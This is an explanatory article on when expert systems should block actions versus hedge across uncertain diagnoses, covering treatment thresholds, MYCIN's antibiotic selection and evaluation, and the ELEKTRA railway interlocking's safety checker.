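# Fail-safe and fail-soft behaviour in expert systems: when to veto an action and when to hedge across conflicting diagnoses

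## What it means for an expert system to block an action or to hedge

An expert system is a computer program that applies encoded specialist knowledge to a case and recommends a conclusion or an action. The first well-known examples, from the 1960s and 1970s, were DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and MYCIN, which advised doctors on serious infections. Many such programs stored their knowledge as if-then rules and chained the rules together to arrive at advice. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), the word "expert" implies narrow specialisation as well as competence, and the programs often succeeded because their focus was narrow.

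Clinical decision support is the broader category of software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018) includes alerts, care guidelines, ready-made sets of orders for particular conditions, and diagnostic aids in this category. It now also includes advisers built on language models, which learn from large amounts of text instead of following rules that experts wrote.

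Designers have two broad ways to handle danger in an expert system's advice. A veto is a rule that stops an action when stated conditions hold, whatever the rest of the system recommends. For example, a program might block an order for penicillin because the patient's record shows an allergy. A hedged plan is a set of actions chosen to be acceptable under several diagnoses that are still possible, such as giving an antibiotic that works against each of the bacteria that could be causing an illness. Much empirical treatment, which doctors begin before the cause has been identified, is hedged in this way.

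Vetoes and hedges draw on different traditions. Lucas (1995), in *Logic engineering in medicine*, separates decision theory, which handles uncertainty with probabilities and values, from symbolic reasoning, which represents the structure and meaning of medical knowledge. A veto typically uses symbolic reasoning, but judging whether it does more good than harm requires decision theory.

### Fail-safe and fail-soft

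The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-soft" come from engineering, where they describe what a system does when part of it breaks. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *fail safe* system as one that ends its functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property or life. In the same glossary, a *fail soft* system shuts down only the affected, non-essential functions and keeps the rest running. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) gives two standard fail-safe designs. A ratchet holds a lift in place if the cable breaks. Safety circuits follow a "de-energise to trip" rule, under which the machine runs only while the circuit has power, so a power cut or a broken wire stops it.

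Safety of this kind differs from reliability. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a tank holds flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas may improve safety more. Making a diagnostic program more accurate is like thickening the walls, while adding a veto is more like fitting a valve.

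In *Software Safety*, a teaching module for software engineers, Leveson (1987) told instructors to distinguish between fail-operational (keeping full function despite the failure), fail-soft and fail-safe behaviour in software generally. In writing on expert systems, a close early relative of "fail-soft" is graceful degradation. Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, list it, along with a program's ability to detect the limits of its own competence, among the desirable behaviours that critics thought first-generation programs could not achieve. "Fail-safe" has also had an unrelated use in medical software. A patent application by Borchers, Dalal and Kivela (2007), *Fail-safe risk management system and methods*, uses "fail-safes" for a list of high-risk diagnoses that the software shows the doctor without blocking any action.

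Calling vetoes fail-safe and hedged plans fail-soft is therefore an analogy. A veto is meant to be fail-safe. When there is doubt, it defaults to a state that the designers believe is harmless, usually one in which nobody acts. A hedged plan is fail-soft because the system gives up the best treatment for any one diagnosis but still offers something useful. The analogy is loose, since a veto can fire while every part of the program works properly. In Leveson's order of precedence for safety measures, such a device is an interlock, which prevents a hazard from arising. Interlocks rank above fail-safe designs, which limit a hazard once it exists, and warnings rank last.

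A veto is fail-safe only if doing nothing is harmless. Railway interlocking can hold a signal at red because a stopped train is delayed but safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state, and a sick patient is often in a similar position. Feldman and colleagues point out that survival in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depends heavily on early treatment, such as antibiotics and fluids within one hour. If a veto delays the antibiotic because of a doubtful allergy record, the patient gets worse while the clinician checks the allergy.

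*Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that uses a small language model to support diagnosis offline in poorly resourced clinics and refuses all questions about drug doses. A separate program screens the clinician's text before it reaches the model, so refusals don't depend on the model following an instruction. The program looks for both a request and a hazard, because screening for the hazard alone would also block an ordinary case history that mentions a drug the patient has already had. It handled all 21 test questions correctly, refusing nine and passing 12, but an error-free result on so few questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. The designers regard a wrong dose for a newborn as the most harmful output the system could produce, which is a good reason to refuse. But the newborn may still need the drug, so refusing is harmless only if the clinician can look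 up the dose elsewhere.

### Faults, uncertain diagnoses and conflicting treatments

Discussions of unsafe advice tend not to distinguish between a fault in the system, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and conflict between the actions recommended for different diagnoses.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *John Fox on AI safety*, the British medical AI researcher John Fox distinguished systems programmed incorrectly from systems whose knowledge prescribes inappropriate practice. Formal checking helps more with programming faults. As Lucas notes, sound logic guarantees that a conclusion follows from what the program contains, but not that the contents are good medicine. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, warn that even a well-built system working as intended can give bad advice, for example when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions.

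Uncertainty about the diagnosis is a different problem, in which the program works but the evidence fits more than one disease. An imprecise answer can still be enough for a good decision, as Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, observed of knowledge-based systems in general. For example, if either of two bacteria could be causing an infection and one antibiotic kills both, the doctor can treat it without knowing which is the cause.

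Choosing an action is harder when the remaining diagnoses call for different ones. The conflict may be mild, as when two possible infections need different drugs that a patient can safely take together. But the right treatment for one disease may be harmful in the other. Very low blood pressure, for example, may come from blood loss, which calls for fluid through a drip, or from a failing heart, which extra fluid can make worse. A doctor who cannot yet tell which it is may hedge by giving a small volume and watching the response. More testing reduces uncertainty and repair removes a fault, but hedging is useful only when the diagnoses call for different actions.

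A patient may also have two diseases at once. *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* reports that most of the early medical programs had difficulty with such cases. Treating both diseases is then full treatment, even if the prescription looks the same as a hedge.

### Contraindications and stops

Most medical vetoes are based on a contraindication, a feature of the patient that makes a treatment harmful. A contraindication is absolute if no benefit could justify the treatment, and relative otherwise. Severe immune deficiency is an absolute contraindication to many live vaccines. A past stomach ulcer is a relative contraindication to a blood-thinning drug because it raises the risk of bleeding. A patient with a dangerous clot may need the drug anyway.

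A rule can take account of this. Lucas reproduces one from a cancer-treatment program that rejects an action if it is avoidable and would aggravate a hazardous side effect of something else in the plan. The rule therefore does not reject the action when the patient has no alternative. Without the avoidability condition, it would treat every relative contraindication it covers as absolute.

How firmly the software blocks an action is a separate choice. A soft stop is an alert that the user can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. Going ahead despite the alert is called an override. A hard stop blocks the order, either outright or until the user takes a substantial step; Feldman and colleagues give the example of calling a pharmacist. As a starting point, hard stops suit absolute contraindications and soft stops suit relative ones.

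Feldman and colleagues report that well-designed hard stops do better at changing unsafe plans. *SimClinician* (2025), a paper on psychologists working with diagnostic AI, describes hard stops as disruptive to clinical work and often leading to unsafe workarounds, and presents soft stops as a middle ground. Both accounts summarise earlier studies, and both could be right, because if a clinician abandons a blocked order and obtains the same drug by another route, the order record will still show a changed plan.

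### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treating it is better than withholding treatment. They deliberately chose a simple case: the patient either has a particular disease or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the net harm of treating a patient who does not. B and H are in the same units, and both compare treating with withholding treatment.

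Treatment brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. It is the better choice when

pB > (1 − p)H.

Moving the term in p from the right-hand side to the left gives p(B + H) > H, and therefore

p > H/(H + B).

Suppose an antibiotic saves a patient with a bacterial infection nine days of illness on balance, and adds one day for a patient without one. The threshold for treating is then a probability of infection of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a probability of 25%, treatment saves an average of 1.5 days (0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 1). At 5%, it adds an average of half a day. So a doctor can be right to treat a disease that the patient probably does not have, and a program that treated only when the diagnosis was more likely than not would withhold a lot of useful treatment.

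A hospital can set such thresholds in advance because, as *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* notes, the harms and benefits can come from population norms. Individual patients differ from these norms. A relative contraindication typically raises the harm H, which raises the threshold. With an absolute contraindication, treatment does net harm even to a patient who has the disease, so the benefit B is negative and no probability of disease is high enough to justify treatment.

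The rule covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends it to treatments that sometimes fail. Suppose the nine days in the invented case are ten days saved minus one day of side effects. If the drug works in only six of ten infected patients, B drops to five days and the threshold rises to 1/6, about 17%.

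In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing as a third option alongside treating and withholding treatment. The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and orders a test in between. Likewise, a program that would otherwise veto an action can often ask for a test first.

Hedging becomes an option once there are two candidate diagnoses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient has either disease X or disease Y. The standard treatment for X is worth ten units if the patient has X and does eight units of harm if the patient has Y. A milder plan is worth four units under X and three under Y. The two plans are equally good on average when the probability of X is 11/17, or about 65%. At 50%, the milder plan is worth 3.5 units on average and the standard treatment 1.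 At 90%, the milder plan is worth 3.9 units and the standard treatment 8.2, so hedging gives up more than half of the available benefit. A designer who will not accept any chance of the eight-unit harm would still hedge at 90%. That designer is judging plans by their worst case instead of their average, which is defensible but needs its own justification.

### The break-even test for a veto

The same reasoning works for a rule that blocks. Suppose that a fraction q of the blocked actions would each have done net harm H, and that the rest would each have brought net benefit B. For each action it blocks, the rule prevents harm of qH on average and gives up benefit of (1 − q)B. Blocking is better only when qH > (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

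q > B/(B + H).

This is the treatment threshold seen from the other side. For the same H and B, the two break-even points add up to one.

A hypothetical rule blocks 100 orders for a drug. Each harmful order would have done the patient six units of harm, and each good order would have brought two units of benefit. The rule breaks even if 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, of the blocked orders were harmful. If 20 were harmful, the rule prevents 120 units of harm but blocks 160 units of benefit, a net loss of 40. If 30 were harmful, it prevents 180 and blocks 140, a net gain of 40.

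The fraction q is the share of blocked orders that were dangerous. A rule can block every dangerous order and still fail the test because it also blocks too many safe ones.

A rule that does more good than harm on average may still be too broad. Suppose that, of the 30 harmful orders, 28 were among the 50 patients with poor kidney function and only two were among the other 50. Blocking orders for the first group gains 124 units and blocking them for the second loses 84, so a rule confined to the first group does about three times as well as the original. A well-calibrated veto fires only where the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected benefit it blocks, so it would allow orders for the second group.

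The result also depends on what happens after the block. The figures so far assume that the patient gets nothing instead. If another drug would bring every patient 1.9 units of benefit, blocking a good order loses only 0.1, a harmful order leaves the patient 7.9 units worse off than the substitute would, and break-even falls from 25% to 1.25%. A veto therefore loses less benefit when a good substitute exists, which is the practical reason to write "avoidable" into a rule. If a phone call can lift a hard stop, the benefit lost by blocking a good order is mostly due to the delay. For a soft stop, the calculation should include only the orders that users change, since an override leaves the outcome as it was.

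### Two senses of calibration

Both tests need well-calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the cases a program rates at 20% turn out to have the disease. Decision theory assumes this calibration. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) describes the theory's rational agent as working from well-calibrated estimates of how likely events are. He also drew attention to research on biases in human judgement, which are marked when people estimate probabilities. An expert system that takes its probabilities from experts may therefore take on their biases too.

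In its other sense, calibration means matching the strength of the response to the risk. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* applies this to machines, where a mild failure should alert the user and a dangerous one should bring the system to a safe state. Fox and Thomson recommend that the stringency of quality and safety procedures be proportional to the clinical risk. They were writing about how developers build and check a system, but the principle also applies to individual warnings, which can range from a quiet on-screen note for low risks to a hard stop for high ones. The top level of their tentative risk scale is for systems whose advice could itself cause significant harm, such as by recommending a contraindicated drug, and the level below is for systems that might only overlook a need for treatment. The break-even test instead gives equal weight to a unit of benefit lost through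 a block and a unit of harm caused by a drug, so anyone who thinks causing harm is worse has to build that extra weight into H.

A program can be calibrated in its probabilities but not in its responses, or the reverse. If it correctly puts the chance of a mild rash at 3% but blocks the drug outright, its response is far too strong. If it puts the chance of serious harm at 40% when the true figure is 60%, its estimate is badly off, but it is still right to block because both figures are above the break-even point of 25%.

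## MYCIN: treating several possible infections at once

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s. It dealt first with bacteria in the blood and later with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A laboratory needs time to grow and identify an organism, and a patient with bacterial meningitis can die before the result arrives, so MYCIN recommended empirical treatment in the meantime. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), collects the project's papers.

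MYCIN hedged by recommending a small set of drugs that together acted against every organism likely to be responsible. It also vetoed individual drugs within that set. A vetoed drug usually had a substitute, so the prescription could change without leaving any suspected organism untreated.

### From rules to a list of organisms

MYCIN had about 200 if-then rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe gives an example in *Details of the Consultation System*: if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is negative on the Gram stain, a standard laboratory dye test, it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule attaches the number 0.8 to this conclusion.

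That number is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion on a scale from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain). Zero means that there is no evidence or that the evidence is evenly balanced. To apply a rule, the program takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. If two rules support the same conclusion with results x and y, the program combines them as

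x + y(1 − x).

Factors of 0.4 and 0.3 therefore combine to 0.58. Further supporting rules push the total towards 1.

MYCIN originally gave too much weight to evidence against an organism. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, gives an example in which eight or nine rules support a conclusion with a combined strength of 0.999 and a single rule opposes it with a strength of 0.8. The early program subtracted 0.8 from 0.999, which left 0.199. It treated any value of 0.2 or less as unknown, so one contrary finding could cancel any amount of support. A revised formula, in use from about 1977, divides the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths and gives about 0.99 in the same example.

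The 0.2 cut-off also caused trouble with weak clues. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, gave some of them factors as low as 0.05 and relied on the formula to add them up. Two clues at 0.1 combine to 0.19, just below the cut-off, and a third raises the total to 0.27. In emails from 1976 that the chapter reprints, William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that such sums make sense only if the clues are independent. His example was a set of rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which gave small positive weights to clouds and to a forecast with a 20% chance of rain, and a large negative weight to summer. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula made rain unlikely, although Clancey would have expected it. Yu replied that his clues were independent, and that separate rules caught subtle cases that combined rules would have missed.

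Certainty factors reflected danger as well as likelihood. One rule suggests treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can also infect burns. The experts who wrote the rule gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Raising an organism's score has much the same effect as lowering its treatment threshold, but someone reading the rule cannot tell how much of the factor represents likelihood and how much danger.

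After running its rules, MYCIN ranked the organisms by certainty and cut the list at the largest gap between scores. If the scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, for example, it would drop the fourth organism. It also distinguished the "most likely" organisms, which the treatment had to cover, from "less likely" ones, which the treatment could leave out if covering everything would take three or more drugs.

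### Finding a small set of drugs

For each kind of organism, MYCIN had a list of drugs and figures from Stanford's laboratory for how often the organism was sensitive to each one. About 96% of the hospital's *Pseudomonas* samples were sensitive to gentamicin, for example, but only 65% to carbenicillin. If the laboratory had tested the patient's organism, MYCIN used those results instead.

The first version of the program picked the best drug for each organism and then looked for overlaps. Its developers kept adding patches for special cases until they could no longer predict how a change would affect the advice. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes the three-step replacement, which first appeared in 1977.

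1. **Rank.** For each organism, rules sort the drugs into first, second and third choices. They consider sensitivity, side effects, whether the patient is already taking the drug, and whether doctors should save it for more serious diseases.
2. **Propose.** The program pools the drugs for all the organisms and proposes combinations in a fixed order. It tries one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then a first choice with a second choice, then a first choice with a third. Larger combinations come later.
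3. **Test.** A proposal must cover all the most likely organisms, must not contain two drugs of the same class, and must not include a drug that is contraindicated for the patient. The first proposal to pass all three tests becomes the recommendation.

Choosing the best drug for each of four organisms could mean prescribing four drugs, but Clancey notes that patients usually need no more than two. Extra drugs bring side effects, interactions and cost, and broad treatment also encourages antibiotic resistance.

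The program sometimes recommended more drugs than it needed to cover the suspected bacteria. In a second case in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, an appendix to the 1984 book, the program recommends two drugs for a three-year-old girl with suspected meningitis. The user proposes carbenicillin alone, which covers both suspected bacteria. The program rates it as worse than the pair because it is only a third choice for one bacterium and a second choice for the other.

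### Where contraindications enter

A patient's allergies, age or pregnancy can each rule out a drug. Tetracycline, for example, is unsuitable for young children, whose bones and teeth are still developing. Bennett and Scott, in *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection*, add that MYCIN does not recommend it for pregnant or breast-feeding women. In the revised algorithm, if such a rule excludes one drug, the program rejects the whole proposed combination and moves on to the next. This test comes last only because its rules take a lot of computing, and the order doesn't affect the result because a proposal must pass all three tests.

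The original version was less absolute. Its contraindication rules had their own certainty factors, and Shortliffe notes that the program could still recommend a mildly contraindicated drug if other evidence strongly favoured it, much as a doctor might with a relative contraindication.

Some vetoes ruled out drugs that would not work. If the patient had meningitis, one rule excluded cephalothin, vancomycin and several other antibiotics with complete certainty. Bennett and Scott explain that many drugs in cephalothin's family do not pass well enough from the blood into the brain. For these drugs, the benefit B in the break-even test is close to zero, so blocking them loses almost nothing.

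Resistance normally lowers a drug's rank without ruling the drug out. If the organism appears resistant, a typical rule makes the drug a third choice, so the program can still use it when better combinations fail.

The kidneys clear gentamicin, so a normal dose can build up to a toxic level in a patient with poor kidney function. Bennett and Scott work through the case of a 70-kilogram man whose body removes the drug at 57% of the normal rate. MYCIN offers to cut his usual dose of 119 milligrams every eight hours to 70 milligrams, or to keep the full dose and give it every 14 hours. The doctor can also choose an interval, such as 12 hours, and the program calculates the dose. The 14-hour schedule produces the highest peaks and also leaves the drug below its effective level for the longest time. Vetoing gentamicin for patients with kidney disease would have been simpler, but it would often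 have removed a drug that the combination needed.

In one of Clancey's examples, the program recommends chloramphenicol and gentamicin for a patient with four suspected organisms. When the user vetoes chloramphenicol, the program substitutes methicillin and gives gentamicin a larger role. The new combination still covers all four organisms, but the program rates it as "substantially inferior".

MYCIN's vetoes applied only to its own recommendations. A doctor could enter a different prescription, and the program would check it for contraindications and compare it with MYCIN's own recommendation. The doctor could still reject the advice, so the vetoes could not block a prescription.

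### One patient, from organisms to prescription

The main case in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* is a 34-year-old man whom doctors at Stanford had treated without MYCIN's advice. He had a headache or similar symptoms, abnormal neurological signs and a weakened resistance to infection. His spinal fluid contained many white blood cells and very little sugar, but a stained sample showed no organisms. He had serious burns and had caught the infection in hospital.

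A rule for hospital-acquired bacterial meningitis supported *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.75. The program had assigned a factor of 0.98 to the infection being bacterial. The product of the two is 0.735, which the program printed as 0.74. The same rule also supported *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and, with a factor of 0.3, staphylococcus. The patient's burns strengthened the case for *Pseudomonas*, and another rule added pneumococcus, a common cause of meningitis.

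The final list contained *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and pneumococcus, all on clinical evidence alone. Staphylococcus was missing, so the program did not deliberately cover every organism its rules had suggested. The treatment may still have given some protection, because Clancey's example ranks gentamicin as a second choice against staphylococcus.

The program next asked about drug allergies. The man had none, and it considered ampicillin with gentamicin. It then asked about his kidney function, which was normal, and his weight, which was 70 kilograms. It recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours, both into a vein. It also suggested considering a small daily dose of gentamicin into the spinal fluid.

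The man had been receiving cephalothin for six days when the meningitis appeared. MYCIN normally favours continuing a drug that might work, but cephalothin was on the list of drugs excluded in meningitis, so the program left it out of its recommendation.

The user then asked for an alternative without ampicillin. The program replaced ampicillin with penicillin and reported that the two combinations were equivalent.

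| Suspected organism | First recommendation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Ampicillin with gentamicin (first choice) | Gentamicin (third choice) |
| *Pseudomonas* | Gentamicin (second choice) | Gentamicin (second choice) |
| *Klebsiella* | Gentamicin (third choice) | Gentamicin (third choice) |
| Pneumococcus | Ampicillin (first choice) | Penicillin (first choice) |

Calling the combinations "equivalent" overstates their similarity, because the treatment for *E. coli* has dropped from first to third choice. The program rates each drug by its lowest rank among the organisms it covers. Both combinations therefore count as one first-choice and one third-choice drug, and the comparison doesn't reflect the drop for *E. coli*.

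### The 1979 evaluation

An earlier test of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports a blinded test on meningitis, first published in 1979.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. In six of the ten, a stained sample of spinal fluid had shown no organism. MYCIN and eight people each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case up to the start of treatment. The eight were five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student. The treatment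 that the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis judged the prescriptions. The judges did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a computer program. Each judge first recorded their own choice of treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

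| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases with a treatable organism missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
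| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test found that the ten prescribers differed overall (p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the leading specialists. MYCIN tied with the treatment actually given on the number of cases in which most judges found the prescription acceptable. These results suggest that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists on these cases.

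The judges often disagreed with one another, which is partly why even the top score was only 65%. In one case, most of them agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rated it unacceptable. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases.

MYCIN always covered the organism that turned out to be responsible, while the human prescribers failed to do so seven times. Five of these failures were in a case of tuberculous meningitis, where the prescribers gave ineffective antibiotics or none. In the other two, one prescriber gave no drug for a meningococcal infection and another gave too little of the only drug chosen for a fungal infection.

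MYCIN's treatment did not get approval from a majority of the judges in three cases, and in all three it had chosen penicillin alone. In one, the judges split evenly between penicillin and penicillin with chloramphenicol. In the other two, which turned out to be group B streptococcus and *Listeria*, most judges wanted two drugs. Penicillin covered the organism each time, but the judges who wanted a second drug thought MYCIN had hedged too little, given what a doctor could have known at the start.

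The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they hedged more, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues describe MYCIN as relatively selective in the number of drugs it chose, but give no matching count. They point out that overprescribing is not always a mistake, since doctors can stop unnecessary drugs once the laboratory has identified the organism.

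No patient in the study was treated on MYCIN's advice, so the ratings cannot show whether the program would have saved lives or reduced side effects. Someone had also summarized the relevant facts in advance, which a busy doctor would have to do alone. Raters scored each prescription as a whole, so the study did not measure how often MYCIN's vetoes prevented harm or excluded a useful drug. Yu and colleagues left open the program's effect on patient care, its cost, its legal implications and whether doctors would accept it, and MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

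### Why one prescription could cover the whole list

MYCIN's suspected organisms were competing explanations for a single illness, and one antibiotic often acts against several of them. The program therefore did not need very precise estimates of how likely each organism was.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 experiment in which Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this with the ten evaluation cases. They rounded the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules to coarser and coarser scales. With four values from 0 to 1, the list of organisms changed in five cases but the treatment changed in only one. With three values (0, 0.5 and 1), the list changed in nine cases, but the treatment stayed the same in seven.

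The experiment measured how stable MYCIN's advice was, not whether it was correct, but it suggests that hedging made up for some of the weaknesses in the system's arithmetic. According to the chapter, there would have been reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis. Heckerman and Shortliffe later set out the limitations of certainty factors in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They favoured belief networks, which represent similar connections but follow the laws of probability.

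The drugs could also mostly be given together. Neither ampicillin, given for pneumococcus, nor gentamicin, given for *Pseudomonas*, made the other infection worse. Concentrated penicillins such as ampicillin can inactivate gentamicin, so the program's advice included a warning not to mix the two in the same bottle. Such a warning would not help if the treatment for one suspected disease were dangerous for a patient who had the other, as can happen when a doctor has to distinguish a heart attack from a tear in the aorta.

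MYCIN's plan could also cover a diagnosis that needed no antibiotic. For the three-year-old girl, the possible causes were a virus and two kinds of bacteria. MYCIN recommended supportive care for the virus and ampicillin with chloramphenicol for the bacteria. If she had only the virus, she would receive two unnecessary drugs and face their side effects for a few days, but bacterial meningitis could kill her without antibiotics. Combining the two antibiotics was also a hedge, because some strains of one of the bacteria, *Haemophilus influenzae*, had become resistant to ampicillin. Once the laboratory had tested the strain, the doctor was to stop whichever drug she did not need.

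## ELEKTRA and OaSiS: safety rules for railway signals and cancer treatment

A railway interlocking can stop an action, whereas MYCIN could leave a drug out of its advice but could not stop a doctor from prescribing it. The interlocking controls the signals and the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or another), and it prevents signallers from setting conflicting train movements. According to Railway News' *Railway Interlocking Systems Explained*, a signal can show "clear" only if the points on the route are locked in the correct position, the track ahead is empty and there is no conflicting route.

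ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking for Austrian railways, used expert-system rules to enforce safety conditions. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a separate module meant to guarantee that the system stayed safe. The prototype had about 100 to 200 safety assertions, written as if-then rules. MYCIN also used if-then rules, but to gather evidence for uncertain conclusions, whereas ELEKTRA's assertions were conditions that every command had to satisfy.

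According to *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995), development began in 1985 and the first working installation followed in 1989. About 15 were running by 1995.

### The safety bag

ELEKTRA has two channels that developers wrote in different ways so that the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both, a principle called design diversity. One channel works out how to carry out the signaller's command, and the other checks the result against the safety rules. Engineers often call this kind of checker a "safety bag".

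Suppose a signaller asks for a route from a platform to the main line. The first channel works out which points to move and which signal to clear. The safety bag compares the resulting commands with the state of the track and blocks them if they break a rule. It doesn't have to find a better route or take the timetable into account, so it can be much simpler than the program it checks. Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* likewise says that such monitors prove only that the system does not enter or remain in an unsafe state, not that the main program is correct.

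ELEKTRA also runs on triplicated hardware, so if one of the three computers breaks, the other two can carry on and trains keep moving. But three computers running the same faulty program would all make the same mistake, so triplication alone gives little protection against design errors, which the second channel is there to catch.

The two channels can still fail together. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, a history of the field by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, considers designs in which a test accepts or rejects a program's output. These designs fail mainly because of related faults, either in two versions of the program or in a program and its test. For example, if both of ELEKTRA's channels relied on a track plan that left out a siding, both might approve a dangerous route. Protection of this kind is also expensive. In one working system the paper cites, fault tolerance added 42% to 71% to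 the cost of development, from functional specification to system testing.

ELEKTRA's design has lasted. A later Thales product page, *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, still lists ELEKTRA with two different software channels and approval at SIL 4, the highest of four safety levels. Its long service is good evidence that a railway can run with a veto of this kind, but not of how often the safety bag stopped a dangerous command or delayed a safe one.

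### Why a veto suits a railway

A railway veto easily passes the break-even test because a red signal usually only delays trains. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as a delay, blocking is worthwhile even if only about one blocked command in 100,000 would have caused a collision. A long failure still carries some risk, because staff may have to authorise train movements by radio or telephone, without the interlocking's protection. That risk is a good reason to use triplicated hardware as well as a safety bag.

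Engineers can also write down the rules in full, because the track layout is fixed, sensors detect where the trains are, and signallers have a limited set of commands. The rules have to be general, because there are too many dangerous situations to list. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) describes an ELEKTRA installation with 188 points at a marshalling yard in Wels. If each can lie in two positions, there are about 4 × 10^56 possible combinations. A general rule that points must be locked before a train passes over them covers all of these.

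Powell and colleagues describe how the Airbus A320 uses a veto in flight, when stopping is not an option. Each flight control computer has two lanes with differently designed programs. Both lanes calculate the commands for the control surfaces, but only one sends them. If the results differ, the computer cuts off its own output. This could be disastrous with only one computer, but it is safe on the A320 because another takes over immediately, and four can control the aircraft's pitch.

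Software engineers use a similar arrangement called a recovery block. If a program's result fails an acceptance test, the system runs an alternative program and tests that result too. It falls back on a safe state only if no alternative passes. MYCIN searched for drug combinations in much the same way, rejecting one proposal and moving on to the next, but it had no harmless state to fall back on if every combination failed.

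Railway engineers have recently tried pairing a machine-learning model with a safety checker. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) gives the example of a model that examines images and proposes that a track is free. An independent controller checks the proposal against rules about the track's geometry, such as its gauge and curvature. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) reports that the company tested the approach successfully in work for the International Union of Railways. Safety depends on the controller alone, so nobody has to explain how the model reached its answer, but nothing else in the design protects against a hazard that the rules overlook.

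### Sound reasoning and unsafe advice

John Fox led research on medical expert systems at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. He argued that developers had to show both that a system's logic was sound and that the system was safe, meaning it kept hazards to a minimum.

Suppose a program uses data on which antibiotics kill which bacteria to recommend gentamicin for a serious infection. The patient has just received cisplatin, a cancer drug that, like gentamicin, can damage the kidneys. The advice is dangerous even though every step of the program's reasoning may be valid, so a search for logical errors would not catch the problem. A separate rule about drugs that damage the kidneys could catch it, much as ELEKTRA's safety bag catches a bad route.

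Another remedy, from decision theory, is to count kidney damage against giving gentamicin. In his 1990 article, Fox recommended that builders of expert systems learn decision theory, but he did not think it was enough on its own. Classical methods choose well among options that somebody has already set out, but they offer little help in recognising that a decision is needed, working out what kind of decision it is or drawing up the options. Fox also thought they were inflexible when something unexpected happened, so a person might have to supervise them closely.

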